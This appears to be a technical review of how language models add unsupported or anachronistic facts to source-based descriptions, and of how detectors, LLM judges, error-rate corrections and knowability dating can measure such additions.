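*Three Regimes* describes one result that comes close to this situation. In a 2024 study, Cheng and colleagues put an irrelevant passage before a question that the model could already answer, such as medieval poetry before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*. In over 60 percent of cases, models disregarded the answer they had learned. So even a source that doesn't mention a fact makes models less likely to recall it, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. The study differs from captioning in that its models were asked a question, whereas nobody asks a caption writer about 2020.

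Models rely less on the source text when a photograph, rather than a name, identifies the subject. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a text with a false claim about a celebrity, building or artwork, and identified the subject either by name or by photograph. Asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer in 2 percent of cases when it had the name and 83 percent when it had the photograph. When the model has the name, early attention to the text suppresses the feed-forward layers that would load the associated facts. A model takes longer to recognise a photograph, and by then those layers have already loaded the facts. Asking the model to reason step by step barely helped. The gap varied widely, and the larger Gemma-3-27B hardly showed it. Catalogue entries that a model writes from photographs of famous places are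 still likely to contain more outside knowledge than summaries of text.

### Detecting outside knowledge from inside the model

A word may be unsupported if it depends little on the source and heavily on the feed-forward layers. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built a detector based on this idea in *ReDeEP*. They used Llama-2-7B's texts from the annotated RAGTruth collection and defined two scores.

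The external context score measures how much the model uses the source. For each attention head, it averages the vectors of the 10% of source tokens that the head attends to most, then compares that average with the vector of the word being written. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model relies on recall. It converts the vectors just before and just after a feed-forward layer into word probabilities and calculates how much the layer changed them.

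In responses with errors, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a lower average context score than in clean responses. The heads most closely tied to errors tended to be copying heads, which carry tokens forward from earlier text. Late feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying those late layers disrupted the model's prediction of clean responses more than the same changes elsewhere did, so the link is more than a correlation. More often than not, the heads had attended to the right part of the source, but the model lost that information in later processing.

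For each word, the detector adds up the knowledge scores of the selected layers and subtracts the context scores of the copying heads, with weights fitted to labelled data. It then averages the results over the response.

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) objected that choosing the right heads and layers takes a lot of tuning for each model and dataset. Their method measures the same two influences without that choice. To measure the source's influence, it calculates next-word probabilities twice, once with the real document and once with an unrelated one. If the probabilities hardly differ, the document contributed little. To measure recall, it tracks how late in the layers the model settles on its final word, assuming that settling later means more added knowledge.

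The table gives Yeh and colleagues' results for both detectors on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of answers to questions. They are measured in AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty response above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | LUMINA, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, HalluRAG | LUMINA, HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
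| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA is only slightly better than the other detector on RAGTruth, the more varied collection, and both would misrank roughly one pair in four for most models. The HalluRAG scores look much stronger, but a simple measure of the model's uncertainty already reached 0.91 on HalluRAG for Llama-2-7B.

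Both methods need a model's internal vectors, which companies don't provide for most commercial systems. LUMINA partly avoids this problem, because an open model can read the source and another model's text and calculate the scores itself. Yeh and colleagues tested this on responses from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some open models scored other models' text about as well as their own.

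Neither detector targets true additions, because the labels group them with contradictions and inventions, which are far more common in RAGTruth. Averaging scores over a whole response also dilutes the effect of one added sentence in a long text, so word-by-word scores would be more useful to a checker.

The theory behind the scores is also in dispute. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined two Llama models at the point where they write the number of a cited source in a long report. Feed-forward activity was stronger for correct citations than for wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was confirming what it had read against what it had learned in training. Their task is narrower, and they had only 200 wrong citations, but the result means that heavy recall is not by itself a sign of error, since a model can draw on both the source and its training when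 it writes a true statement that the source supports.

Access to model internals may add little to a checker's accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared popular detectors on text written from retrieved documents and found that asking a language model to judge the output was competitive, though all the methods left ample room for improvement. Language model judges also often pass true additions as consistent with the source.

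### Charts that contradict expectations

A model can also report what it already knows instead of what the source shows. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, demonstrated this with bluffbench, a test from the data analysis software company Posit. A model writes code to plot a dataset, receives the chart, and describes it. In 11 tasks, the researchers had secretly altered a well-known dataset. One change flipped the horsepower column in a table of cars, so that fuel efficiency appeared to improve with power. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that efficiency fell with power, as it does in the original data.

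Another 13 tasks used invented data with suggestive names. In one, exam scores were unrelated to hours of study, except for a cluster of very high scores at 20 to 25 hours. The models did better on these tasks but still missed the pattern in a large share of them.

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) then looked for the cause by testing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one altered dataset, large diamonds were cheaper than small ones. None of the models ever reported that price fell with size, and Opus 4.5 described a strong positive relationship between the two.

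The models could read charts well. On plots with neutral names such as "x" and "y", Opus 4.5 scored 92 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent and GPT-5.2 100 percent. When they received only the image and did not write the code, they scored 100, 87 and 97 percent. The errors appeared when the names created an expectation that the data contradicted.

Altman and Couch tried several fixes, with these results:

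| Fix | Altered familiar data | Invented data with suggestive names |
|---|---|---|
| The model first writes a memo on the visual pattern, ignoring labels and prior knowledge | No improvement | Accuracy rose to 92 percent |
| The memo plus extended reasoning | No improvement | Some improvement |
| A separate copy of the model, without the conversation, describes the chart first | No improvement | Little improvement |

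In the third fix, the separate copy usually described the chart correctly, including the falling diamond prices, but the main model treated the description as unreliable or did not use it. When the researchers placed the correct description at the start of the main model's answer, scores rose, mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text. The model still tended to return to its own interpretation.

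These failures have become much rarer. Posit (2026) reported in June that the best score on the altered familiar datasets had risen from 9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 33 percent for GPT-5.2, 67 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 73 percent for Claude Fable 5. The newer models' training data might have included the test, but in July Posit (2026) found that the trick also mostly failed in longer, more realistic sessions. When the team had models alter the data and then showed them a chart of the original relationship, the models reliably pointed out that the change was missing.

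Posit's bluffbench2, a harder successor to bluffbench, tests models on ordinary charts with subtle data faults, and the top score is 16 percent. The team attributes the low scores mainly to limited vision, since models usually mention the same faults when they are a little more visible.

Overriding data is a stronger effect than adding to it. A model that reports rising diamond prices contradicts the chart, so its description is false. But a description can report every trend correctly and still mention the pandemic, so the higher scores don't show that models now add fewer outside facts.

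### Old titles in newer news

*Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* introduced TempoSum in 2023 to test how summarisers trained on older text handle newer articles. The summarisers all predate ChatGPT, and the articles, from 2020 to 2022, involve political offices that had changed hands after the models were trained. A 2021 article opens with "President Joe Biden", but the summary by PEGASUS, a leading summariser at the time, calls him "Vice President". Another summary calls David Cameron prime minister during the coronavirus outbreak, although the article names Boris Johnson.

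PEGASUS included outdated facts in 39.8 percent of its summaries of the newer BBC articles, but only 3.9 percent of its summaries of CNN articles. General pre-training explains little of the BBC figure, because a model without it reached 33.3 percent. The researchers point to the example summaries used in the final stage of training. The BBC examples often contained names missing from the article, while the CNN examples stayed close to the wording of their articles. A model trained on examples like the BBC ones learns to add information the source doesn't contain. The outlets and articles also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

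Newer studies find the same tendency in question answering. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 keynote paper, reports that a passage is least likely to change a model's answer about a fact that changes over time, such as who holds an office. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) finds that some models give an outdated answer even though they have learned the newer one. Adding a date to the prompt recovers the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of such cases.

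In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), outdated passages pulled models the other way, from newer knowledge back to older answers. This is a fault if the user wants today's facts, but a faithful description of an old document requires it. None of these studies repeats TempoSum's summaries with a current model, so there is no current figure to compare with the 39.8 percent.

### Training and prompts that encourage additions

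After their initial training, modern models are trained on instructions and sample answers. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three collections of such data depended on text supplied by the user. A model may therefore learn to give that text less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on it improved performance on tasks that require close reading, which supports this explanation.

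Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training reduced the share of memorised answers by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but increased it by 21 in the Ministral-3 Instruct models.

Developers also train models on ratings of their answers, and many people suspect that raters reward background and explanation. A judge gave KAHAN's market reports higher scores than plain ones, which is consistent with this idea, but the reports differed in more than their background, and nobody used the scores to train a model. To establish that such a preference leads models to add facts, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, one with the preference and one without, and count the true additions each makes.

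Prompts are easier to test, but the evidence is still indirect. KAHAN's reports included economic context more often than reports from a direct prompt. However, that comparison tests a whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for "insight" or "context". Such requests plausibly lead models to add facts, since the table often doesn't contain an explanation.

Models also add interpretations that nobody requested. In bluffbench2, models asked only for a plot sometimes added a fitted trend line, and Posit found that they were then much less likely to notice the fault in the data. The line isn't an out-of-scope addition, because it comes from the data.

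## Checking each claim against the source

A checker who has only the source and the finished text can find out-of-scope additions in four steps: split the text into claims, find the part of the source that bears on each one, decide whether the source supports it, and look up whether the unsupported claims are true. Truth has to be checked last because a checker can mistake a true claim for a supported one. The annotators who accepted "the 2014 shortlist" for the Booker Prize probably did so because the year was right, and language models often make the same mistake.

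### Splitting the text into claims

A single verdict on a whole text tends to hide one unsupported sentence. *Averaging Bias* tested this on four collections of summaries, where each summary had one human label. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five open models grade every sentence, then combined each summary's grades both by taking the lowest, which follows the definition, and by taking the average. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

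The researchers also reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had judged faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The same pattern appeared when they compared whole sentences with the smaller claims inside them, so even a sentence can be too large a unit to check.

An out-of-scope addition may be only a few words long. Suppose a model describes the invented bus table in a sentence that makes three claims: "Boardings, which later collapsed in the pandemic, peaked in October 2018, still the record month."

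| Claim | Does the table support it? |
|---|---|
| Boardings peaked in October 2018 | Yes |
| Boardings later collapsed in the pandemic | No |
| October 2018 is still the record month | No; this needs later figures |

A hurried reader would approve the whole sentence because its main clause is correct. Each claim on the list should make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns and years in place of "the following year". The claims must keep words such as "still" and "first" from the original sentence.

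Current systems usually have a language model do this step. *SAGE* (2026), which answers questions about ancient Chinese documents, splits each answer into claims and labels them supported, contradicted, insufficient or not applicable. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) prompts its judge for the "material" parts of a claim and allows a verdict of "supported" only if the evidence supports all of them. The judge therefore decides what is material and could dismiss the remark about the pandemic as an aside. In a scope check, every added fact should count as material. A model that splits text can also drop an aside or insert a date of its own, so it helps to compare the list of claims with the original text.

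### Finding the passage or cells

The checker next looks for the part of the source that would support each claim. In a table, the checker finds the relevant rows and columns and does any calculation the scope statement permits. In a long document, the checker usually searches for the names, dates and numbers in the claim.

Even a simple text search can find many additions. Cao and colleagues tested a rule that treats a name, date or number as an addition if it appears nowhere in the article. The rule was right for 93 percent of the entities in a test set of news summaries. A checker can therefore start by listing every name, date and number that the source lacks. The list will include legitimate calculations, such as "a tenth", and miss additions made in the source's own words, such as "still the record month" or a conclusion that is too broad.

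*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful search. For each name, number or noun phrase, the method picks the most relevant passage in the source and scores the match on wording, meaning and numerical agreement. It then scores the match again with that passage removed, or with punctuation and capitalization removed. If the score drops sharply, the match was probably a coincidence of wording. A claim about bus use in 2020 could easily produce such a match, because it shares most of its words with the title of the bus table.

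### Deciding support, then truth

A judge needs three possible verdicts on whether the source supports a claim: supported, contradicted and not stated. Judges easily confuse the last two. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests a model's encyclopedic knowledge, includes a rule in its judge prompt that a claim is never refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it, with three worked examples. Without this rule, a naive judge treats missing evidence as evidence against the claim, which inflates the rate of false claims. In a scope check, the same confusion would cause true additions to be counted as misreadings of the source.

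A judge can also treat a claim as supported merely because it is true. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical answers against quotations from medical guidelines, tries to prevent this through instructions. The judge must rely on the quotation alone for support, without using outside knowledge. It may use the question that prompted the answer to understand a claim, but not as evidence for it. If the judge is unsure between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit.

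Instructions alone may not be enough, so *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) adds a mechanical check. A program accepts "supported" only if the judge identifies at least one passage that supports the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher, and reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This check suits true additions because a judge that recognises the pandemic still has no table cell to cite. But it could cite the wrong cell, so a person should read a sample of the cited passages.

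In the last step, the checker looks up only the unsupported claims in a reference outside the source and records each as true, false or unknown. This saves a lot of work, since most claims in a typical caption don't need the search. These labels also matter when comparing models with human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that people more often add outside context on purpose, while models more often fabricate it, so a score based on the source alone penalises people more.

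### Entailment models, judges and human annotators

Two rates describe how well a checker works: sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims it flags, and specificity, the share of supported claims it passes. A strict checker has high sensitivity and low specificity, while a lenient one has low sensitivity and high specificity.

The checkers that need the least computation are small models trained for the job. An entailment model estimates the probability that a claim follows from the source, and flags the claim if that probability is below a threshold. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a related model that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. The model processes 30 to 60 texts a second on a single graphics processor. On the RAGTruth collection, which also supplied its training data, it reached an F1 score of 79 percent at identifying texts with unsupported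 content, compared with 63 percent for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt. Its F1 score for locating the exact unsupported words was lower, at 59 percent overall and 45 percent for news summaries.

A large language model costs far more to run as a judge than a model that returns only a verdict and a probability. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model of the second kind, on 495 claims with human labels. A true claim counted as unsupported if the evidence did not entail it. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents. Their balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, was almost the same, at 74 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 73 percent for Jev.

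However, GPT-6 Astra accepted 14 percent of the unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 23 percent. The published counts imply a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.73 for GPT-6 Astra, so it also flagged more than a quarter of the supported claims. Setting it to reason more raised the cost to $10.70 and reduced the share of unsupported claims it accepted by only one percentage point.

Checkers differ most in how strict they are. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

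| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| The judge from OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The small citation model, GPT-4o and the entailment model separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, with AUROC scores of 0.87 to 0.90, but their thresholds for counting a claim as supported differed. When Goo and colleagues ran all five checkers on the same cited answers from research agents, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent. Agreement on which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

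An audit of Reddit's AI search tool, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), found a similar gap. Of 2,000 claims, the small checker MiniCheck marked 28.8 percent as unsupported, a language model judge marked 11.0 percent, and both marked the same 8.7 percent. A published rate of unsupported claims is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the checker and its settings.

A checker that outputs a score can be made as strict as the task requires. Goo and colleagues score a set of claims that people have labelled as unsupported, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and choose the threshold from that list. With 99 labelled claims and a target of catching 90 percent, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported claim then has at least a 90 percent chance of being flagged, if it resembles the labelled ones. If the labelled set consists mostly of obvious inventions, the guarantee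 won't apply to true additions.

The judge should also come from a different family than the model that wrote the text. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rated 33.7 percent of the facts supplied by a system built on DeepSeek-V3 as strictly faithful, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 14.1 percent. Qwen was the more lenient judge when the system ran on Qwen, so a general difference in strictness doesn't explain the gap. A judge from another family may still have learned the same well-known facts, and so may accept true additions that the source doesn't support.

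Human annotation is the slowest method, but the other two depend on it for their labels. Trained people can agree well on a clear question. Cao and colleagues report a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.81 for labels on individual entities. People agree much less on the exact words at fault, as the Quintd data showed. For a large collection, it makes sense to have a small model or a judge read everything and people label a sample.

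### Why judges pass true additions

The only reason for a judge model to reject a true addition is that the source doesn't contain it. A false addition also conflicts with what the judge learned in training, but a true one often matches it, because the judge has learned the same fact as the model that wrote the text.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built FHSumBench to test whether a judge can tell if a summary is faithful to its article and if it is factually correct. They took news summaries that earlier researchers had checked and inserted a short description after a name. For example, in a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, the true addition calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one calls it "a city in America". The set has 1,336 summaries, of which 501 have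 a true addition, 410 have a false one and 425 have none.

GPT-4o scored 0.46 on macro F1, which gives each category equal weight, compared with 0.32 for guessing. A two-stage method that searched the article and then outside knowledge raised the score to 0.50. The appendix gives the percentage of summaries that each method classified correctly.

| Method | True addition | False addition | No addition |
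|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 41 | 95 | 51 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 22 | 94 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, article and outside knowledge searched together | 48 | 83 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, article searched first | 44 | 83 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct verdict | 18 | 94 | 76 |

The published macro scores make GPT-4o look worse than it was. Its macro recall for direct verdicts is 0.465, which is the sum of its three accuracies divided by four, while the score for guessing divides by three. The fourth category is probably "faithful but false", which GPT-4o's two yes-or-no answers allow but which no summary in the set belongs to. Dividing by three for both gives GPT-4o 62 percent and guessing 32 percent. GPT-4o was weak mainly on the true additions. Searching the article first raised its average to 64 percent.

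Step-by-step reasoning made that weakness worse. Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made on true additions when it reasoned this way. In 19 of them, it reported no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the inserted words were faithful to the article. For example, a summary about a health study described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article did not. GPT-4o's reasoning described the phrase as factual but irrelevant, yet it still called the summary faithful.

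The two-stage method corrected 11 of those 19 errors. It splits the summary into claims, looks for support in the article, identifies what is missing, and only then searches a knowledge base. Wikidata covered only 36 percent of the entities, so GPT-4o wrote the knowledge base, and some entries described the wrong period. For an article from 2016, one entry described Donald Trump as the president who served from 2017 to 2021. A checking tool can therefore introduce anachronisms, so the outside reference needs a date just as the source does.

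FHSumBench covers only a narrow kind of addition. Every insertion is a short description, of a kind many readers would welcome, of something the article already mentions, and none reports an event from another period. Some of the summaries labelled clean may also contain true additions, because Qi and colleagues removed only false additions from one of the two collections they used. A few of GPT-4o's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

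### Judges released since GPT-4o

Related tests of newer judges gave mixed results. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers to questions against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed instructions would accept answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also lost much less accuracy than the ordinary version. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem in the judges that had it.

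GPT-5's result shows that a recent judge can follow the reference over what it learned in training when the two conflict. A true addition creates no such conflict, so such a judge might still fail to flag one.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, come closer to measuring how often correct answers lack support in a source. Human annotators judged 499 of 900 answers from three small models to be factually correct. The researchers asked several judges to flag anything that a short reference answer did not support. Of the 499 correct answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 381, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84, and a strict entailment model flagged 468.

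Valjakka and colleagues count these flags as errors because they aim to measure factual correctness. In a check of source support, many of the same flags would be right, and a judge that didn't raise them would be wrong. The exact number is unknown because nobody labelled whether the reference supported the answers. Added detail clearly accounted for a large share of the flags, since removing the extra material from a set of answers cut the share of correct answers flagged from 53 to 23 percent.

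Two leading models of 2026 thus applied the same instruction very differently. When the prompt was about factual correctness instead, their results were much closer, with 76 and 54 of the correct answers flagged. Anyone who plans to use a judge can test how it applies the instruction by adding statements known to be true, such as the sentence about the pandemic, to a few dozen otherwise sound captions and counting how many it flags.

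### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Cao and colleagues tried to separate true from false additions without asking a judge at all. Their method hides one entity in a summary and has two models estimate how likely that entity is to fill the gap. One model sees only the rest of the summary, which gives the prior probability. The other also sees the article, which gives the posterior probability. If e is the entity, c the rest of the summary and S the source, the two quantities are:

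prior = P(e | c)

posterior = P(e | c, S)

For an entity of several tokens, each model multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in order.

In a caption for the bus table, the gap in "the busiest month was ___ 2018" could be filled by any of twelve months. "October" might have a prior of 0.1 and a posterior of 0.9, because the table shows that October was the busiest. In "bus use fell in the ___ pandemic", "2020" might have a probability of 0.7 with or without the table, because the models learned the date in training. An invented "2013 pandemic" would have a very low probability in both cases. These figures are made up to illustrate the method.

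A simple classifier then compares each entity with the labelled entities that have the most similar probabilities. It also takes into account whether the entity appears in the article. To train and test it, Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 news summaries by BART, a summariser of that period. They found 917 hallucinated entities, of which 441 (48 percent) were true. Leaving out the 55 that contradicted the article brings the share to 51 percent. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the annotators counted an addition as false if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

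The classifier correctly judged whether an entity was true in 91 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the best alternative. It was no better than the simple word search at deciding whether an entity came from the article (both were right 93 percent of the time), because supported entities and true additions both tend to have high posterior probabilities.

On FHSumBench, the method scored 0.3205, almost the same as guessing (0.3185). It recognised 24 percent of the true additions and 60 percent of the false ones, but only 10 percent of the summaries with no addition. This is probably in part because it judges each entity separately, so a single mistake can make the result for a whole summary wrong. The inserted descriptions also differ from the additions that BART wrote itself. The method is still useful for showing why confidence is poor evidence of source support, but it isn't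 a practical checker for current models.

### Turning flags into a rate

A judge misses some out-of-scope claims and flags some sound ones, so the share of claims it flags can differ from the share that are actually out of scope. A checker who knows both error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

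Suppose a judge reads 200 captions with eight claims each, 1,600 claims in all, and marks 120 of them as out-of-scope additions. The flag rate is 7.5 percent. Suppose also that the judge's sensitivity to such additions is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.98. The flags come from two groups, real additions that the judge caught and other claims that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

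Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.075 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.58 = 9.5 percent

The counts confirm the result. A rate of 9.5 percent means about 152 additions. The judge catches 60 percent of them, or 91, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 1,448 claims, or 29, for a total of 120 flags. The same rate works out to about 76 additions per hundred captions, so a rate per claim is not comparable with a rate per text.

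The next step is to work out how far chance could have moved the figure. Claims in the same caption are not independent, because a model that brings up the pandemic once may well do so again in the next sentence. The within-caption correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that the claims are unrelated and 1 means that all the claims in a caption get the same verdict. With eight claims per caption and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of:

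1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

The 1,600 claims therefore carry as much information as about 941 independent ones. The standard error of the flag rate is the square root of 0.075 × 0.925 / 941, or 0.86 percentage points. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the 7.5 percent flag rate gives a 95 percent interval of 5.8 to 9.2 percent. Applying the correction to both ends gives an interval of 6.6 to 12.4 percent for the true rate.

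A checker who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole captions instead. A program draws 200 captions at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the corrected rate. It does this several thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results.

Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires claims that people have labelled without seeing its verdicts. These have to include unflagged claims, because some of them may be additions the judge missed. Suppose that in an earlier batch of the same size, also with 120 flags, annotators label all the flagged claims and a random 400 of the 1,480 unflagged ones. They find 91 real additions among the flagged claims and 16 among the 400 unflagged ones.

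Each unflagged claim in the sample stands for 3.7 claims, so the 16 additions found among them mean the judge missed about 59 in the whole batch. It correctly flagged 91, so its sensitivity is 91 / (91 + 59), or about 0.6. Dividing 91 by 91 + 16 would give 0.85, which is far too high because it leaves out the unflagged claims that nobody labelled. The judge also wrongly flagged 29 of about 1,450 sound claims, so its specificity is 0.98.

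The interval of 6.6 to 12.4 percent treats these two rates as known, but they are estimates too. The 16 missed additions could easily have been 10 or 22 by chance. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval to roughly 6 to 13 percent. The result also depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught only 40 percent of the additions, about the share GPT-4o recognised in FHSumBench, the same 120 flags would imply a true rate of 14.5 percent.

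Reporting a single sensitivity for all unsupported claims would also be misleading, because judges catch false additions much more easily than true ones. The annotators should therefore complete the last step of the check and record which unsupported claims are true.

Published error rates can't replace a labelled sample from the same kind of text. Do Rosario and Atef's counts imply a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.73 for GPT-6 Astra. With those rates, the formula turns a flag rate of 7.5 percent into about minus 33 percent. A judge with that specificity would have wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 1,600 claims even if every caption had been sound. Any change to the judge, its prompt, the writing model or the type of source requires a new labelled sample.

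## Checking whether a claim was knowable at the time

After a checker has found the unsupported claims in a text and identified which are true, it still has to determine whether anyone could have known each of them on the reference date. This separates temporal leakage from background that was already available. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) define leakage precisely enough to test individual claims.

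### The date a claim became known

Let K(t) stand for everything that is public knowledge at time t. It only grows, because the definition assumes that the public never forgets anything. The date of a claim c is then:

τ(c) = the earliest t at which c is in K(t), or someone could derive c from K(t)

A claim c leaks if τ(c), the date it became knowable, is later than the reference date. Definitions and other timeless truths have a date of minus infinity, so they never leak. A claim that combines several published figures takes the release date of the last one, even if nobody did the calculation until years later.

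The date a fact became knowable often differs from the date of the event. Zhang and colleagues date a company's annual revenue by the release of its accounts, not by the year the accounts cover. A statistical office may revise its 2018 total in 2020, and an archive may open the minutes of a 1990 meeting in 2021. The public could not have known the revised total before 2020 or the contents of the minutes before 2021. The knowable date can also come before the event, because people often know about an event before it happens.

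The table applies the definition with a reference date of 31 December 2018. The revision and the minutes are invented.

| Claim | Date of the event | Date it became public | Leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus use fell in the pandemic | 2020 | 2020 | Yes |
| The revised boardings total for 2018 is lower | 2018 | 2020 | Yes |
| A councillor opposed the new route at a private meeting | 1990 | 2021 | Yes |
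| Tokyo is due to host the 2020 Olympics | 2020 | 2013 | No |
| Deregulation opened bus services outside London to competition | 1986 | 1986 at the latest | No |

The deregulation claim passes this test, and only the scope statement keeps it out of the bus caption.

Applied literally, the definition also flags part of the bus table. Nobody could have published the December 2018 total by 31 December 2018, so the rise from 2015 to 2018 was not yet public knowledge on that date. A checker can fix this by counting everything in the source as known. Moving the reference date to the table's publication date would also work, but it would let in other facts that became public between the two dates.

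The definition counts only public knowledge, which is not always the right standard. The people at the 1990 meeting knew about the councillor's objection that day. If the source is a diary by one of them, the standard should be what the diarist could have known.

A false claim never becomes public knowledge, so the formula gives it no date at all.

### Sorting claims before dating them

Zhang and colleagues turned the definition into an automatic pipeline for checking forecasts. A model receives a question about an event whose outcome is already known, along with a reference date before the outcome. The model writes a prediction and explains its reasons. The pipeline then splits the reasons into claims and assigns each claim to one of nine categories.

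| Category | Example | Date or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless definition | The formula for a forecasting score | Never leaks |
| Stable attribute | The US Supreme Court has nine justices | Passes without a search |
| State at a given time | Demand for oil was falling in late 2019 | Earliest source that confirms it |
| Measurement | A company's annual revenue | Release of the figure |
| Comparison | One company had more debt than another | Later of the two sources |
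| Event | A company won a contract | The event or its announcement |
| Publication | A newspaper reported a market share | Publication of the article |
| Outcome of the question | A player's new salary, if the question asks for it | Always leaks |
| Consequence of the outcome | The new salary took the team over a tax threshold | Always leaks |

If a claim fits several categories, the pipeline assigns it to the most serious one. The top two and bottom two categories in the table need no search, and they covered 30 to 50 percent of the claims.

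For the remaining claims, a small language model judges whether the forecasting model's date is plausible. If the date is missing or implausible, the pipeline retrieves up to three web results and has a model extract the earliest reliable date. It treats a vague date as the last day of the period it covers, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks but also causes false alarms. With a reference date of 30 June 2023, a fact dated only "2023" would count as a leak even if it had been public since January.

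One of the paper's examples asks whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a reference date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims. Three described events in August, including the tweet. Three more described a settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August. The search results showed that the settlement happened on 29 September, after the reference date, so all three claims leaked. The last claim gave the size of the fine, which answered the question.

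In this example, the pipeline also misclassified the tweet and the other August events as timeless definitions, so it never looked up their dates. Its verdict was right only because those events happened before September. It would have passed an October event misclassified in the same way.

Stable attributes are risky too, especially with old sources. The Supreme Court has had nine justices continuously only since 1869, so that fact could be an anachronism in a description of a document from 1865. When checking historical descriptions, it's safer to require a date for every claim except strict definitions.

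### Weighting claims by their effect on the conclusion

A leaked claim may decide a forecast or barely affect it. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The forecasting model makes its prediction again and again from different subsets of the claims. The Shapley value of a claim is the average change in the prediction when that claim joins the others, taken over every order in which the claims could be added:

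φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

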